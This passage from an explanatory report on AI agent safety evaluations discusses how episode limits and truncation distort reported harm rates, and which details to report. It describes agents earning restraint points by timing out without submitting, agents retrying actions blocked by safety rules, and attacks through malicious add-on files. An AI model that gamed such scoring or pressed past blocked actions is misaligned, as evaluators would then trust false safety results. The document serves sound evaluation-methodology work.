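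Scoring rules can also reward a time-out as if it were good judgement. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) asks agents to find promising drug targets in artificial medical data. One of its datasets contains no real targets, and an agent that nominates nothing earns 15 points for restraint. The scoring program treats a missing submission as an empty one. Six of the eight episodes that earned the 15 points ended without a submission, although the prompt included a warning that running out of turns "scores nothing". Any safety test that rewards inaction can have this flaw.

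Benchmarks also differ in what they count towards the limit. Mind2Act World counts actions that the software rejects, but not repeated network requests. Seip and colleagues allow 50 screen actions but don't count those their safety rules block, so an agent can keep attempting forbidden actions until it reaches the separate limit of 70 planning turns.

### What a truncated run can show

If an agent causes harm before an episode is truncated, that harm is a valid observation whatever would have happened next, but a run without harm shows only that none occurred before the truncation.

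Suppose a safety test has 100 runs. Ten cause harm, 60 finish without harm, and 30 hit the limit with no harm so far. The reported rate of harm depends on how the researchers treat those 30:

| Treatment of the 30 runs | Rate of harm |
|---|---|
| Count them as harmless | 10% |
| Leave them out | 14% |
| Count them as harmful | 40% |

If 10% of runs cause harm within the time limit and another 30% are still going when they reach it, the harm rate without a limit could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. Leaving out the unfinished runs gives a rate in between, but this assumes that they resemble the runs that finish, and they are often longer and harder. It is most accurate to report both figures.

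Longer runs also give an agent more opportunities to cause harm. If the chance of harm is 0.1% on every turn, the chance of harm at least once is about 6% over 60 turns and 14% over 150. Adding more runs of the same length does not show how the agent behaves in longer ones. If 300 runs of 60 turns cause no harm, researchers can be fairly confident that harm occurs in fewer than about 1% of 60-turn runs, but they have no direct evidence about later turns.

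Some harms appear only late. *SkillHarm* (2026) tests whether malicious add-on files can make agents do damage. In 192 of its 879 cases, the damage is expected to appear only during a second task, so the benchmark checks for it after that task. A test that stopped after the first task would count the agent as safe. The benchmark also reports the attack success rate among runs in which the agent used the dangerous file, and counts explicit refusals separately. These figures help distinguish an agent that resisted an attack from one that never encountered it.

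An agent can also appear to resist an attack because carrying it out takes too many steps. Seip and colleagues noticed this in an existing benchmark, where the legitimate tasks took one or two steps but some harmful ones required visiting several pages. So they included harmful goals that the agent could reach on the current page, one page away or several pages away. If an agent carries out only the short attacks, the others may have failed because of their length. Seip and colleagues count only completed attacks, which excludes any that the agent is partway through when it hits the step limit.

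### What to report

Six details would make safety results easier to compare and reproduce:

- The limits in training and testing, in steps, turns and tokens. Zhu and colleagues' trained programming model beat the original with ten turns and lost to it with a quarter of them.
- The cause of each ending. Policy B had a low cost because it fell over, and most of the restraint scores in DrugTargetWorld went to runs that submitted nothing.
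- The share of runs that hit a limit. In the example with 100 runs, the 30 that did so leave the rate of harm anywhere between 10% and 40%.
- How those runs count in the score. The same unfinished run could earn zero under PAST-Bench's rule and partial credit under Mind2Act World's.
- The length of a step and which actions count as one. Half a second of speeding can cost a robot 25 or 50, and benchmarks disagree about whether a rejected action uses up a step.
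- The versions of the environment, dataset, model and surrounding software. Bug fixes and dataset conversions can move episode boundaries, and the developers of the 60-turn coding agent did not keep a record of the versions of some command-line programs they had used.
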